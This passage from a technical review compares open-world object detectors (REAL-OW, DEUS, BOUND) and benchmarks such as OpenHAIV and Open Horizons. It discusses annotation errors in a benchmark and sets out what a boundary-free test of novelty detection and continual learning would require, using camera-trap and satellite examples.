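*REAL-OW* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that, unlike ORE, BOUND and DEUS, stores no old pictures. It freezes most of a pretrained detector and trains small additional matrices (low-rank adaptation). All tasks share one set of matrices, and each new task adds its own. REAL-OW trains about 2 million weights, while comparable transformer detectors train 40 million.

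To decide whether a region contains an object, REAL-OW measures how far its features $x$ lie from the cloud of known objects, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$d(x) = \frac{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{1+\beta\ln(1+|\Sigma|)}$$

The numerator is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The denominator grows as the cloud spreads out, which happens as classes accumulate without replay, so the detector becomes more tolerant. Training alternates between two phases. The first draws known objects together, and the second widens the energy gap between known and presumed unknown objects. On the second task of the original benchmark, removing the second phase lowered unknown recall from 26.9 to 21.0 per cent. Removing the first phase lowered mAP on the earlier classes from 59.4 to 47.8.

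In its paper's comparison, REAL-OW has the best results, but the comparison leaves out O1O and DEUS, which find far more unknown objects. *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (Heo, Park and Park, 2026) introduces DEUS, which fixes 64 directions in feature space for known objects and 64 for unknown ones, and computes an energy score from each set. Training pushes labelled objects towards the first set, regions that the detector itself has labelled "unknown" towards the second, and background to the border between them. On the first task of the original benchmark, this method raised unknown recall from 36.8 to 65.1 per cent without lowering known mAP. The gain on satellite images was also large, but DEUS found only 28 to 30 per cent of unknown objects in the second and third tasks.

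Results from different papers on the original benchmark are hard to compare because its label files contained duplicate annotations. When Heo and colleagues corrected the error and reran an earlier detector, PROB, its unknown recall on the first task rose from the published 19.4 per cent to 28.3. The recall of OrthogonalDet, the system DEUS builds on, rose from 24.6 per cent to 36.3. REAL-OW's comparison uses the older figures for both detectors, so its lead of less than a point over OrthogonalDet on that task means little.

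Zhang and colleagues, who built BOUND, the detector with a tree of categories, suggest that detectors still miss so many unknown objects because they learn what an object looks like mainly from the known classes, and so find only unknown objects that resemble those. A camera trained on four large mammals might well mark a warthog as unknown but miss a tortoise. BOUND's tree has the same weakness. On the original benchmark, it placed 15 to 30 per cent of the unknown objects it found in the right broad category. On the version that keeps related classes together, the figure was only 4 to 5 per cent, because a network that has never trained on any food cannot place an apple under "food".

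Learning in the benchmark also depends less on detection than the benchmark's description suggests. The dataset supplies labeled examples of all 20 new classes for the next task, whether or not the detector found any. A detector that missed every giraffe in one task gets the same giraffe pictures in the next as a detector that found them all. In a real reserve, the warden could label only the pictures that reached her folder.

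### Benchmarks that join the steps

In *OpenHAIV*, a detector flags pictures that seem new, a clustering method groups them, and a class-incremental learner trains on the groups. The test uses OpenEarthSensing, a collection of 157,674 satellite and aerial pictures in 189 classes. In the first session, the system learns 94 classes from labelled pictures. In the second, it receives an unlabelled set that mixes pictures of those classes with pictures of the other 95. Accuracy was 91.3 per cent after the first session. After the second, it depended on the combination of detector and learner.

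| Detector | LwF (distillation) | EWC (weight penalty) | iCaRL (replay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 42.1% | 28.9% | 50.3% |
| Largest raw score | 44.1% | 29.8% | 51.3% |
| ViM, which combines features and scores | 43.5% | 31.3% | 33.8% |

*OpenHAIV* attributes the drop to pictures of known classes mixed in with the supposedly new ones. A system that kept its 91.3 per cent on the first 94 classes and learned nothing afterwards would score about 45 per cent over all 189, if every class counted equally. Seven of the nine combinations scored lower than that. The choice of detector changed iCaRL's result by more than 17 points but LwF's by only two, a difference that testing the detectors alone would not have shown.

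OpenEarthSensing can also test detectors when the camera changes. The highest softmax probability separated known classes from similar unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.88 under ordinary conditions, but only 0.61 with infrared pictures. The joined test doesn't include camera changes, and its single later session always brings new classes.

*Open Horizons: Evaluating Deep Models in the Wild* tests detecting new classes and learning them separately. For detection, Bhatti and colleagues train a last layer on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes and treat the other four as unknown. With CLIP's features, four detection scores reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88. With features from two networks pretrained on ordinary labelled pictures, the best was 0.71. They count unknown pictures as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of known pictures that a detector wrongly flags as unknown when it catches 95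 per cent of the unknown ones. FPR95 was 38 per cent with CLIP and the energy score. At those rates, the camera in the base-rate example would catch 95 of its 100 novel pictures and also send the warden about 3,700 known ones.

To test learning, Bhatti and colleagues use a different network and a different split of the same dataset. The system starts with seven classes and learns three more, one at a time, from 1, 5 or 10 labelled pictures. The best method reaches 84.7 per cent with ten pictures. The experimenters choose clean, labelled examples for the learner, so the detector's errors do not affect its results.

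### What a test without boundary information would need

Such a test would run on one long stream in its natural order. Known animals would make up most of it, new species would be rare, and some would appear only once. Some months would have no new species, and conditions such as fog or infrared imaging would change how known species look. A system designed to find something new at every stage would then raise false alarms.

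The system would receive no starting signals, no number of classes, and no labels except those it asked for. If it could ask a person questions, the score would include the number of questions, and the person would label only the pictures the system sent them. A species the system missed would then stay unlearned, which current detection benchmarks do not allow. Designers would have to set every threshold in advance using other categories, and keep the same settings across several streams with different rates of novelty.

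Experimenters still need class boundaries to test boundary-free learning, because they measure delay and accuracy against labels hidden from the system. These labels fix how fine the categories should be. Korte and colleagues point out that even methods that locate task boundaries automatically need a criterion from the experimenter, and that different criteria give different boundaries in the same stream. A fair test could score a system at several levels of detail, for example "zebra" and "mountain zebra".

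On-the-fly category discovery comes closest to testing boundary-free learning. During the stream, the system gets no labels, is not told when new classes appear or how many there are, and must classify every picture. But most of the pictures in the usual bird test show novel species, and the novel classes are not introduced over time. The usual score also doesn't measure detection delay or false alarms, both of which SAIL-ON measured.

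Jeon and colleagues' camera-trap records, which cover real sites for months, provide material for a closer test. Experimenters could present each record in order, withhold the list of expected species, and include the rare species that Jeon and colleagues held out.
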